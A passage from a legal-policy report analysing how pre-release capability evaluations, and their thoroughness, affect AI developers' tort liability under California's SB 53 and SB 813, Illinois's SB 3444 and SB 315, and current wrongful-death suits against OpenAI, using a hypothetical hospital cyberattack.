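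For a demonstration after the fact to be fair, the expert should use the same version of the model and only methods and tools that were available before its release. Getting the model to write a worm with tools released in September would show little about what testers should have found in April. If the developer has retired or retrained that version, the family would need a court order for access to a preserved copy. Judges can also exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation. There is no settled standard for elicitation, so the developer would accuse the family's expert of inventing one for the trial, and the family would accuse the developer's expert of the same.

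The family might avoid much of this dispute by looking at how the developer tests models when it wants a high score. Suppose the developer gave the model 20 million tokens per task for the benchmark results in its launch announcement, but only 2 million in the safety test. The developer could have an innocent reason, such as keeping the safety results comparable with those of older models. Still, jurors would need little technical knowledge to see why the difference matters.

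### Foreseeability and the published framework

Publishing a framework can make it harder for the developer to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. If the framework includes a threshold for cyberattack ability, the company has said in writing that people might use a model like this one to attack computer networks. SB 53 adds to the difficulty by defining catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk".

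The developer's best reply is that the framework concerns models in general. It shows that a sufficiently capable model would be dangerous, and the evaluation showed that this model wasn't that capable. An airline that trains its crews to deal with engine fires hasn't admitted that a particular engine was about to burn. The developer could also argue that it's unfair to hold the framework against it, because California requires it to publish one. If courts treated every listed risk as an admission, companies would write vaguer frameworks.

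This reply is stronger on how much care the developer owed than on whether the harm was foreseeable. California courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and an attack on a hospital network plainly was. The passed test bears only on how likely the harm was. If the test was weak, the framework makes the company's position worse, because the company knew which danger to test for and didn't test for it properly.

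### Causation through the attacker

The RAISE Act expressly preserves a large developer's ability to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm, so the developer can still argue that the attacker's crime, not its testing, caused the death. The clause doesn't strengthen that defense. Under a long-standing principle of tort law, a third party's crime doesn't relieve a defendant whose conduct was careless precisely because it made that crime more likely. Kierans and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear operators, who can be liable for what outsiders do if their security was inadequate. But nuclear liability has special rules, so that comparison would carry little weight in a California court.

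The family must also show what would have happened if the testers had found the ability. The framework helps with this because it has to explain which safeguards the developer applies when a model reaches a threshold. If the developer promised to block requests for self-spreading code once a model scored above a certain level, the family can use that promise as evidence of what the developer would have done with an accurate score. The developer might answer that the man would have got around the safeguard or switched to a rival's model. That answer would be persuasive if a freely downloadable model could already write the same worm, and the family's expert would need to test whether one could.

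Even if the developer loses on causation, the attacker's share of the fault reduces what the developer pays. In California, each defendant pays for non-economic losses, such as the loss of a parent's companionship, only in proportion to its own fault, but any defendant may have to pay all of the economic losses. Suppose the jury awards $10 million for non-economic losses and $2 million for economic losses, and the attacker has no money. If the jury assigns 30% of the fault to the developer, the developer pays $5 million, made up of $3 million for non-economic losses and $2 million for economic losses. If the jury assigns it only 10% because it evaluated the model carefully, the developer pays $1 million and $2 million, for a total of $3 million.

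### Punitive damages

In California a plaintiff can win punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The family normally can't win punitive damages on its own wrongful death claim, but the patient's estate can seek them in a separate claim if the patient survived the attack for a time. Honestly passing the evaluation is a good defense against punitive damages, and poor elicitation alone would seldom be enough for the estate to win them.

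The estate must also connect the misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent of the company. This can be difficult in a large company, where a junior tester's worries may never reach anyone senior. SB 53 could help the estate because it requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for safety staff who believe the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger. The company must normally share their reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a tester used the channel in March to report that the cyber test was far too short, the company's leaders could have trouble claiming they didn't know.

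### The suits now in court

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an evaluation required by law can serve as a defense. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the best-known suits against AI developers allege that a chatbot harmed vulnerable users, a kind of harm outside the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. But some of these suits already involve disputes over testing before release.

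Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over his death. Their original complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that company insiders compressed GPT-4o's safety testing and "overrode recommendations to delay launch for safety reasons". It also alleges that Sam Altman personally sped up the launch in May 2024 while deliberately bypassing safety protocols. Proving that would establish the link to senior management that punitive damages require. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company's response cited risk factors that predated Raine's use of the chatbot and more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed him to seek help. Even if the parents prove that the testing was rushed, they will still have to prove that better testing would have prevented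 his death.

In early 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the Raine case with other California suits against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 cases and reported that Murphy had paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. Coordination lets one judge manage the cases' shared discovery, so several families could use the same records of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequate safety testing, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs'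 motion include negligence per se theories. None of the coordinated cases appears to have produced a ruling on the merits.

In one of the disputes, as in the hospital case, someone other than the user died. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state suit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal suit concerns whether it contributed to his. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to pause the federal suit. He doubted that the state case would resolve every issue in it, and he did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

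In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more negligence suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Some claims leave little room for a defense based on testing. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman who alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to a person the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April a California judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended. A claim like hers depends on what the company knew about one customer, which a capability evaluation completed before release can't show. If the hospital's attacker had discussed his plans with the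 model for weeks and the developer's monitoring had flagged his account, the patient's family could make the same claim.

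## California's SB 813: from a defense for certified models to voluntary verification

Under current law, the family in the hospital example can ask a jury to decide whether the developer tested its model properly. SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in March 2025, could have let the developer end the case with a certificate from a private body, without that question coming up. Legislators removed this protection from lawsuits before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026.

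### Certification as a defense, then as a presumption

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a proposal about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's versions, shows that McNerney replaced the whole text on March 26. The new text proposed private certifiers called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", forerunners of the independent verification organizations (IVOs) in the final law. The state attorney general would approve at least one certifier after considering its staff, its methods and its independence from the AI industry. The certifiers would certify AI developers that chose to apply, exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices.

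Certification would have been an affirmative defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage, as long as it was in force when the injury happened. The only exception was intentional misconduct. If the hospital developer's model had been certified on the day of the attack, the patient's family would almost certainly have lost. Their expert's demonstration would have been irrelevant, because underestimating a model isn't intentional misconduct. The family couldn't have avoided the defense by suing under product liability either, because it wasn't limited to negligence claims.

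The certifier would have decided how much testing a certificate required. In its plan, it had to explain its approach to risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and specify when an updated model would need a new certificate. But the bill set no minimum amount of elicitation, and the attorney general could not modify a plan. The attorney general could withdraw a certifier's approval if advances in technology made its methods obsolete, but someone in the office would have had to notice. Small token budgets in cyber tests became obsolete in roughly this way.

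The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for an April 29 hearing, called the protection "near total immunity". McNerney agreed to replace it with a rebuttable presumption. A court would presume that the developer of a certified model had used due care, until the other side introduced "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption".

This was a much smaller benefit. California law has a weak kind of presumption, which disappears once the other side produces enough contrary evidence, and a stronger kind, which the other side must disprove. The bill's wording resembles the weak kind, so the testimony of the family's expert would probably have been enough to defeat the presumption. It doesn't specify how closely the judge should examine the evidence, though, so a demanding judge might have made this harder. The presumption also covered only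 the developer's care, which isn't the issue in a strict product liability claim.

### The case for legal protection

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, hoped to become a certifier. Dean Ball, then a fellow there, made the fullest argument for this kind of bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, though he wrote that the views were his own.

Ball objects to making AI developers liable for what their customers do, not to tort law in general. He thinks an AI company should probably be liable if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people. He compares AI to electricity, railroads and telephone networks, which support almost everything else in the economy. A power company can be liable if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody sues it when a customer misuses electricity.

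Negligence law covers only foreseeable harm, but Ball thinks this limit would do little to protect AI developers. People use intelligence in everything they do, so it is hard to name a misuse that a developer couldn't foresee. He imagines a world where humans are still basically apes until someone finds a spring whose water gives them full human intelligence and starts selling the water. He asks whether the seller should be liable for everything anyone ever does with that intelligence.

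This is a good argument against making developers pay for all misuse, but negligence law makes a developer pay only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution. The seller of the water would therefore owe nothing for most of what the drinkers did. The comparison with electricity has a similar weakness, because a power company can't supply current that works for toasters but not for computer worms, while a developer can train its model to refuse to write worms and test whether the refusals hold.

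Ball's practical complaints are more persuasive. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the first standards, in whatever order lawsuits arrived, and he fears that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months in its competition with China. Plaintiffs also tend to sue the richest company involved. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Someone harmed by Manus would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, however small its share of the blame. A developer that publishes its model's weights could also face something close to strict liability, because a plaintiff can always point to a safeguard that only a closed model could have had.

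He adds that lawsuits compensate people inefficiently. Victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort suits, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But that program pays people who can't easily sue. Ball's plan has no such fund, so the patient's family could sue only the man who wrote the worm, who probably has no money.

Ball's safe harbor for user misuse was narrower than the defense in the first version of McNerney's SB 813. A developer would lose it by behaving recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It was meant for frontier software and left self-driving cars, robots and drones to existing law. The first version of SB 813 covered any AI model or application and protected developers for any conduct short of intentional misconduct. A developer that stopped its cyber test because the score was still rising might have been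 reckless enough to lose Ball's protection, but it could well have kept the bill's.

Ball also offered weaker alternatives. One would limit the safe harbor to harms below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. Above the threshold, developers would get either a rebuttable presumption or nothing. Developers could then still face claims over the largest disasters, but the limit would not help a family suing over a single death. The other alternative was close to the presumption that McNerney accepted that April. Ball warned that some companies might not join with so little protection.

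The findings in the 2025 versions of the bill contain a broader case for the system that Fathom sponsored. According to the findings, specialist private bodies can update standards faster than government agencies, and a lower risk of lawsuits encourages investment. Legal protection would also give developers a reason to seek certification, which was voluntary, and would start "a race to the top for transparency and safety". A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, writing that AI changes too quickly for traditional regulation to keep up.

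The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet both opposed the original bill, even though it offered their members near-immunity. The Chamber complained that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague, and both groups objected that the bill kept industry out of the certifying bodies.

### The committee's objections

The Senate Judiciary Committee argued that the original defense would set a ceiling on safety. Once a developer had its certificate, it would gain nothing in court by doing more than the certifier asked. The committee contrasted SB 813 with SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that would have set a floor, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

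How serious this objection is depends on the certifier. One that took "heightened care" seriously might demand more than a jury would, and a developer that fell short could lose its certificate and, with it, the defense. But a certifier's requirements can go out of date. Suppose one had accepted a budget of 2.5 million tokens for cyber tests in 2025. When UK AISI published evidence in March 2026 that larger budgets made a big difference, a certified developer would have had no legal reason to test again until the certifier changed its rules. Under the presumption, it would have had one, because an injured person could use UK AISI's findings as evidence against it. The objection therefore has little force against the presumption version.

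The committee also warned that the defense would give companies that deploy AI a reason not to look for dangers. They would lose their protection only for intentional misconduct, so a company that knew less would be safer in court. In the committee's example, a developer sells a certified self-driving application to a fleet operator. The operator notices serious safety problems but puts the vehicles on public streets anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The committee concluded that the pedestrian's family could not sue either the developer or the operator.

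A court might have called the fleet company's decision intentional misconduct, since the company knew about the problems. But the company didn't intend to hurt anyone, and the bill didn't define the term, so the committee's reading is at least plausible. The example is a stronger objection to the bill than to Ball's proposal, which excluded self-driving cars and didn't protect reckless developers.

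McNerney's amendment largely solved this problem. Only developers could use the presumption, so the pedestrian's family could have brought an ordinary negligence claim against the fleet company. The company's knowledge of the defects would have been strong evidence. The developer would have kept its presumption at first, but any reports of the defects from the fleet company might have been enough to rebut it.

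The committee's third concern was that certifiers would compete for clients by being lenient. Under the original bill, every certificate gave the same complete defense, so a developer had little reason to pay for a strict certifier, except perhaps for its reputation. The safeguards were also weak, since certifiers would audit their own independence and the only penalty for a bad one was losing its approval. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify.

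Ball had anticipated this problem. In his plan, if the government revoked a certifier's license, every developer it had certified would lose protection. If two companies used the same lenient certifier and one company's model caused a disaster, the other would lose its safe harbor too, so neither should want a certifier known to be careless. Ball calls this "a blunt instrument", and officials might hesitate to strip several major developers of protection at once because one of them did something wrong. The threat would also do little about an under-elicited evaluation that hadn't yet led to any harm.

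Competition among certifiers would probably have worked differently under the presumption, because a plaintiff could have attacked a lenient body's certificate by showing how little testing lay behind it. A developer that expected lawsuits would therefore have had some reason to pay for a more credible one. But any certificate would still have raised the presumption, so a developer that cared only about that could have bought the cheapest. The April amendments also directed the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for certifiers' plans. The objection therefore still applies to the presumption version, but less strongly.

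The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, questioned whether the bill needed to give certificates any special status. They pointed out that courts can already consider a certificate, so a developer that met a certifier's good standards can use that to argue to the jury that it took reasonable care. They added that an injured person shouldn't lose a claim because a certifier's standards were poor.

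This is an accurate account of existing law, and it counts against the presumption too, which would either have added little to what a developer could already argue or have defeated some people's good claims. Ball would reply that a developer can't know before a trial what a jury will make of its certificate. That is true, but doctors, carmakers and most other defendants in negligence cases face the same uncertainty.

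In their argument, the Consumer Attorneys don't explain why a developer would volunteer for certification if it got nothing special in return. The committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute thought the best option was to make regulation compulsory.

### How the protection disappeared

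The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back in May 2025, and McNerney revived it without the presumption in January 2026. Later versions dealt with lawsuits in other ways.

| Version | Who approves the private bodies | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certification is an affirmative defense, except to claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Certification creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
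| January 2026 | New state AI commission | None stated |
| June 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency | Failing a standard doesn't by itself create liability |
| July 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency | As in June; an audit is also relevant but not conclusive |
| September 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | As in July |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the plan as it stood in the summer. A seven-member commission would write minimum standards for checking whether an AI system complied with state law, and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond compliance. IVOs would specialize in the advanced standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and cybersecurity.

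In August legislators dropped the two sets of standards and the commission, which Assembly staff had expected to cost tens of millions of dollars. The final bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 37 to 0. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, still supported it, and so evidently thought a verification system was worth having even without legal protection.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. SB 813 covers the more specialized auditors who qualify as IVOs.

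### What the enacted law means in court

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text that Newsom signed. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide how an auditor qualifies as an IVO and how it can lose that status. Applicants must show that they are competent and must disclose the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess an AI model's risks and are independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may take money from those companies, but the payment can't depend on the result. An IVO that wants repeat business may still be tempted to go easy on a client.

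The law does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. If a developer is sued over harm from its AI, the fact that an audit was performed under an "identified" standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". In effect, this writes the ordinary rule about compliance evidence into statute.

The provision could matter in a few situations. If the family brought a strict liability claim and argued that compliance with standards is irrelevant to it, as Pennsylvania's courts would accept, the developer could cite the provision in response. The family could also use it, because the law refers to an audit that someone "performed", whether or not the model passed. If an auditor had criticized the developer's cyber test, the family could offer that report to the jury. The law covers companies that modify or use AI as well as those that develop it.

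The enacted law leaves unclear which standards count. Earlier versions directed the commission to publish standards, so a court could have looked them up. The enacted law directs the agency to identify and consider existing standards when it sets the criteria for IVOs, and to set up working groups to help identify them. It doesn't say how the agency marks a standard as "identified", so a court might have to decide whether a NIST guide that the agency merely consulted would qualify. Until the agency identifies a standard, the provision can hardly apply, so it would not help a developer sued over a model audited in 2026.

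An audit may also reveal little about how well a developer tested its model. The law defines a "covered AI audit" as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test promised in the framework it published under SB 53 without checking whether the testers gave the model enough tokens or attempts. When Anthropic supported the final bill, it wrote that IVOs would have the expertise both to assess the models themselves and to "check the homework" of developers. An IVO's report on how well a cyber test elicited the model's capabilities would be much better evidence of reasonable care than an audit of paperwork, but the law describes both in the same terms.

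Under the bill, no one is liable "solely" for failing to meet a standard. This should stop the family from treating such a failure as negligence per se, but they could still present it alongside other evidence. In a letter that CalMatters reproduces, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that the bill gave undefined standards a role in lawsuits and could turn voluntary audits into "a de facto expectation". That could happen if most large developers began to hire IVOs, because a plaintiff could then argue that a careful company would have done the same.

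For now, developers have only a modest reason to volunteer. A developer that is confident in its testing can expect an IVO's report to help it with a jury and customers, but one that suspects its tests are weak would be paying for a report that a plaintiff might later use against it. A voluntary system is therefore likely to miss some of the developers whose tests most need checking. Anthropic has also called for a binding system. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a qualified third party should have to test every model above a certain size for cyber, biological and other severe risks.

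## Illinois: a rejected liability exemption and an enacted audit law

California leaves outside audits voluntary, but Illinois will require them every year from 2028 under SB 315. That law does not protect developers from lawsuits. Another Illinois bill from the same spring, SB 3444, would have protected them from lawsuits over the largest disasters without requiring an audit, but it never reached a vote.

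### Protection only for the largest disasters

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444 on February 4, 2026. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes the bill as an initiative of OpenAI. The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly), covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million in computing costs. Such a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it meets certain conditions.

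A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The bill would therefore have made no difference to the hospital case, in which one patient died and a man used the model to write the worm. But if the hospital had been in Illinois, and the model had followed a single instruction from the man by writing the worm and spreading it to other hospitals by itself, killing 120 patients, the exemption could have defeated every family's claim. If 99 people had died or been seriously hurt, and property damage had stayed below $1 billion, every family could have sued.

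Dean Ball had suggested the opposite arrangement for his safe harbor, with full protection below a damage threshold and less or none above it. One argument for treating catastrophes separately is that a single judgment could bankrupt a developer. But nuclear power, which also has special liability rules, has insurance pools to pay victims. They paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site. SB 3444 had no such fund. The bill also protected developers more readily when a model acted alone than when a person directed it, although a model that can carry out an attack alone is more dangerous.

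### Conditions without a testing standard

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must not have caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly", so ordinary carelessness would not have disqualified it. The bill doesn't limit the exemption to negligence claims, so it would presumably have covered strict product liability too. It also doesn't define recklessness. Courts generally take the term to mean consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that honestly believed the results of a poor test would seldom be reckless.

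The developer must also have published a safety and security protocol and followed it "prior to the release" of the model. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing procedures, danger thresholds, safeguards and monitoring after release. It must state whether and how the developer will use outside assessors, but it may say that the developer will use none. Because the duty to follow the protocol ends at release, a developer could promise to watch for attacks after release, fail to do so, and still keep its exemption unless the failure was reckless.

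When it releases the model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes the test results and the steps it took to address any risks. The developer may redact both documents to protect trade secrets, proprietary information or the model's security.

None of these provisions sets a minimum quality for the tests. The bill doesn't specify tasks, a number of attempts, a token budget or any elicitation, and the transparency report doesn't have to include these details. A protocol with ten attempts at each task would have satisfied the bill as well as one with a thousand.

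The model wouldn't have had to pass, since the bill required only a summary of the results. A bad result would still have mattered, because a developer that saw its model write working worms and released it without safeguards might well have been reckless. A low score for dangerous capabilities would have helped protect the developer from a claim of recklessness, even if the score was low only because the test was weak.

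### Other ways to qualify

Under SB 3444, a developer that had written a similar protocol could instead "be deemed to have complied" by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, or by signing an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement would have to give the agency access to the developer's frontier models, make it easier to evaluate them for dangers such as cyberattacks, and let the government release information about its evaluations of publicly released models.

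Only the bill's European route leads to a standard for elicitation, because the EU's code calls for adequate elicitation. But a developer only has to agree to be bound by the European rules, and the bill doesn't specify what happens if the developer then breaks them.

The federal route could have produced better tests than the developer's own, since a government agency has no commercial interest in the release date. But the bill doesn't require the agency to test the model that later causes the harm, or require that model to do well if it is tested. If the agency found a dangerous ability and told the developer, the finding would matter mainly as evidence that releasing the model was reckless.

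Even that is uncertain on a literal reading. The developer is deemed to have complied with the whole subsection on liability, including the condition about recklessness, so a reckless developer could have claimed that its federal agreement protected it anyway. A court would probably have rejected this argument, because "complied" fits the duties to publish much better than it fits a state of mind.

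Developers could also have qualified for the exemption by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. Large developers already have to comply with California's SB 53, so if a court had found that law similar enough, they would have received the Illinois exemption for doing what California already required.

### Models that seem no different from the last one

A developer does not have to publish a protocol or a transparency report if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference", in capabilities or in the risk of critical harm, between a new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. The exception has a sensible purpose, because companies update their models often and fully evaluating every small change would be expensive.

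The exception resembles the equivalence review in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, except that the developer would have made the comparison itself.

This exception weakens the incentive to look for new abilities. If a developer tests an updated model and finds a material difference, it has to meet the publication duties to keep its exemption. If it doesn't test, it has less reason to foresee a difference. The word "reasonably" limits this effect, since a company that used ten times as much computing power could hardly claim to expect no change. The recklessness condition also limits it, because a developer that skips a test for fear of the result may be consciously ignoring a risk. The exception would have been most useful for modest updates whose effects are hard to predict without testing.

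The bill could also have let developers keep relying on a bad test. Suppose a developer tested a model in late 2025 with a small token budget and missed its ability to write computer worms. In April 2026 it releases an update that is no more capable. By then, UK AISI has published evidence that larger token budgets improve models' results on cyber tests. The developer could still rely on the old evaluation, because the bill calls for comparing the two models, not the methods of testing them, and both models have the same undetected ability.

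### Strong and weak elicitation under SB 3444

The table compares how ordinary negligence law and SB 3444 would apply to the attack that kills 120 patients, assuming that the attack counts as a critical harm and that the developer published both documents.

| What the developer did before release | Ordinary negligence law | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran hundreds of attempts with a large budget and fine-tuning, and saw no success | Good defense, but a jury may decide | Exempt |
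| Ran ten attempts with a small budget, as its protocol promised, and saw no success | The family's expert may persuade a jury that the test was careless | Exempt |
| Stopped the test because the score was rising | Probably negligent, with a risk of punitive damages | Exemption in doubt, because this may be reckless |
| Promised a long test and ran a short one | The broken promise is evidence of negligence | Not exempt, unless it qualified another way |
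| Tested thoroughly, found the ability and added a safeguard that failed | Depends on how good the safeguard was | Exempt, unless releasing the model was reckless |

The bill would have helped a developer with a strong test, mainly by sparing it the cost and uncertainty of a trial. It would have helped a developer with a weak test much more, because that developer was more likely to lose at trial. The developer that found the ability is in a worse position than the one that ran ten attempts, because the families can use its finding to argue that it was reckless. They would still have to show that the developer's safeguard was so poor that relying on it amounted to ignoring the risk.

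### OpenAI, Anthropic and the critics

OpenAI publicly supported SB 3444 in April 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI warned in testimony of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and wanted state laws to lead toward a federal system, according to PPC Land, which drew on reporting by Wired. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI backed "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. These reasons support a uniform safety law but don't explain why developers should be exempt from liability.

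Anthropic announced its opposition in mid-April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). "All liability" was an exaggeration, since the exemption did not cover smaller disasters or reckless conduct.

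Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favors strict liability, told Munis that the bill offered "near total protection" from extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, an expert on AI liability at Drexel University, objected that the law usually holds people responsible for highly dangerous activities regardless of their state of mind. Courts have not clearly put AI development in that category, so in practice the bill would mainly have removed negligence claims.

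The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of the people it had polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. According to PPC Land, the question was whether companies "should be exempt", so the poll didn't measure support for an exemption with conditions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the risks. Insurers would also have a financial reason to ask how thoroughly a developer had tested its model.

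Cunningham wrote in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. In May, OpenAI's Niedermeyer told the Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to a report by the newsletter Transformer reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had supported the bill as a step toward a coordinated national approach, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement.

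That explanation fits poorly with the bill's text. Publishing the protocol and the report was only a condition of the exemption, and the bill had no penalty for a developer that published nothing. Without the exemption, the bill would have required almost nothing. OpenAI may have seen the bill as an opening position, as Cunningham seems to have done. A company spokesperson had said in April that OpenAI would work with Illinois on penalties like those in California and New York.

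The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's bill history, *SB3444* (2026), which lists no vote and no later action.

### The audit in SB 315

By mid-May both companies had endorsed SB 315. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, which made Illinois the third state with such a law, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

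The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, imposes nearly the same main duties as California's SB 53 on the same large developers. But the duty to publish a framework and comply with it does not start until January 1, 2028.

The audit is the main addition. New York's legislature had put one in the original RAISE Act, but it came out after industry opposition. In Illinois, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models and may see unredacted documents. The audit report must cover:

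- whether the developer "substantially complied" with its duties on frameworks, assessments and disclosure
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- the developer's internal controls, in detail
- the methods of the audit and the information that the auditor reviewed

The audit checks compliance, not the quality of the evaluations. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audit's purpose as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". If a framework promised ten attempts at each cyber task and the developer made ten, the auditor would have to report compliance on that point, even if a hundred attempts would have revealed a dangerous ability. The auditor could add that ten attempts were too few, but the recommendations the law calls for are about how to ensure compliance.

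The law lets each developer decide how specific its framework is. A framework that committed the developer to a detailed outside standard for elicitation would give an auditor more to check, but a promise of "appropriate elicitation" is much easier to keep than a promise of 100 attempts with 50 million tokens. The audit therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, even though it also makes them take their promises more seriously.

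Legislators rewrote the audit provisions before passing them. The first version, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), required audits from 2027 but set no qualifications for auditors. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from doing the job, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Later amendments added the rules on competence and conflicts of interest. They also narrowed the audit report, which originally had to list "any identified instances of noncompliance" and now has to describe only material ones. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* attributes the changes partly to requests from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI.

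The trade group TechNet still objected that auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Subjectivity would be a serious problem if auditors had to judge whether a model was safe, but it is a smaller one when they check whether a developer followed its own framework. If that framework is vague, though, they would have to rely mostly on their own judgment.

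### Civil liability under SB 315

SB 315 contains no safe harbor, presumption or defense to a tort claim, and its savings clause leaves ordinary negligence claims intact. Like New York's RAISE Act, it creates no private right of action and lets only the attorney general seek penalties. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and they also apply to a developer that skips its audit.

The test results could matter if the attorney general accused a developer of misleading the public. SB 315 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that wrongly announced that its model couldn't carry out a major attack could cite a careful evaluation in its defense, but it would have trouble showing that the announcement was reasonable if it knew the score was still rising when its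 testers stopped.

Unlike California's SB 813, the Illinois law has no provision on how a court should treat an audit, so the ordinary rules of evidence apply. Suppose the hospital attack happened in Illinois in 2029, after a clean audit. The developer could use the audit report to show the jury that it had followed its framework, which would help if the family claimed that it had not fully followed its own procedures. The report would do little to answer a claim that the procedures were inadequate, and its account of the auditor's methods might confirm that nobody outside the company had examined the elicitation. If the report instead described a material deviation in the cyber tests, the family would have independent evidence of it. The model's tests might also not have been audited by the time of the attack, because the law requires an audit each year rather than for each release, and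 the attack came eight months after the model went on sale.

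## Federal protection in exchange for testing: the SAFETY Act and the AI bills

Congress has traded protection from lawsuits for a safety review before. After the September 11 attacks, companies that made products such as bomb detectors worried that victims would sue them if a product failed to stop an attack. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets a company submit such a product to the Department of Homeland Security, and limits the company's liability if the department approves it. The federal AI bills mostly take a different approach. The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of them, would require outside assessments of the largest developers but protect only the assessors from lawsuits.

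### How the SAFETY Act works

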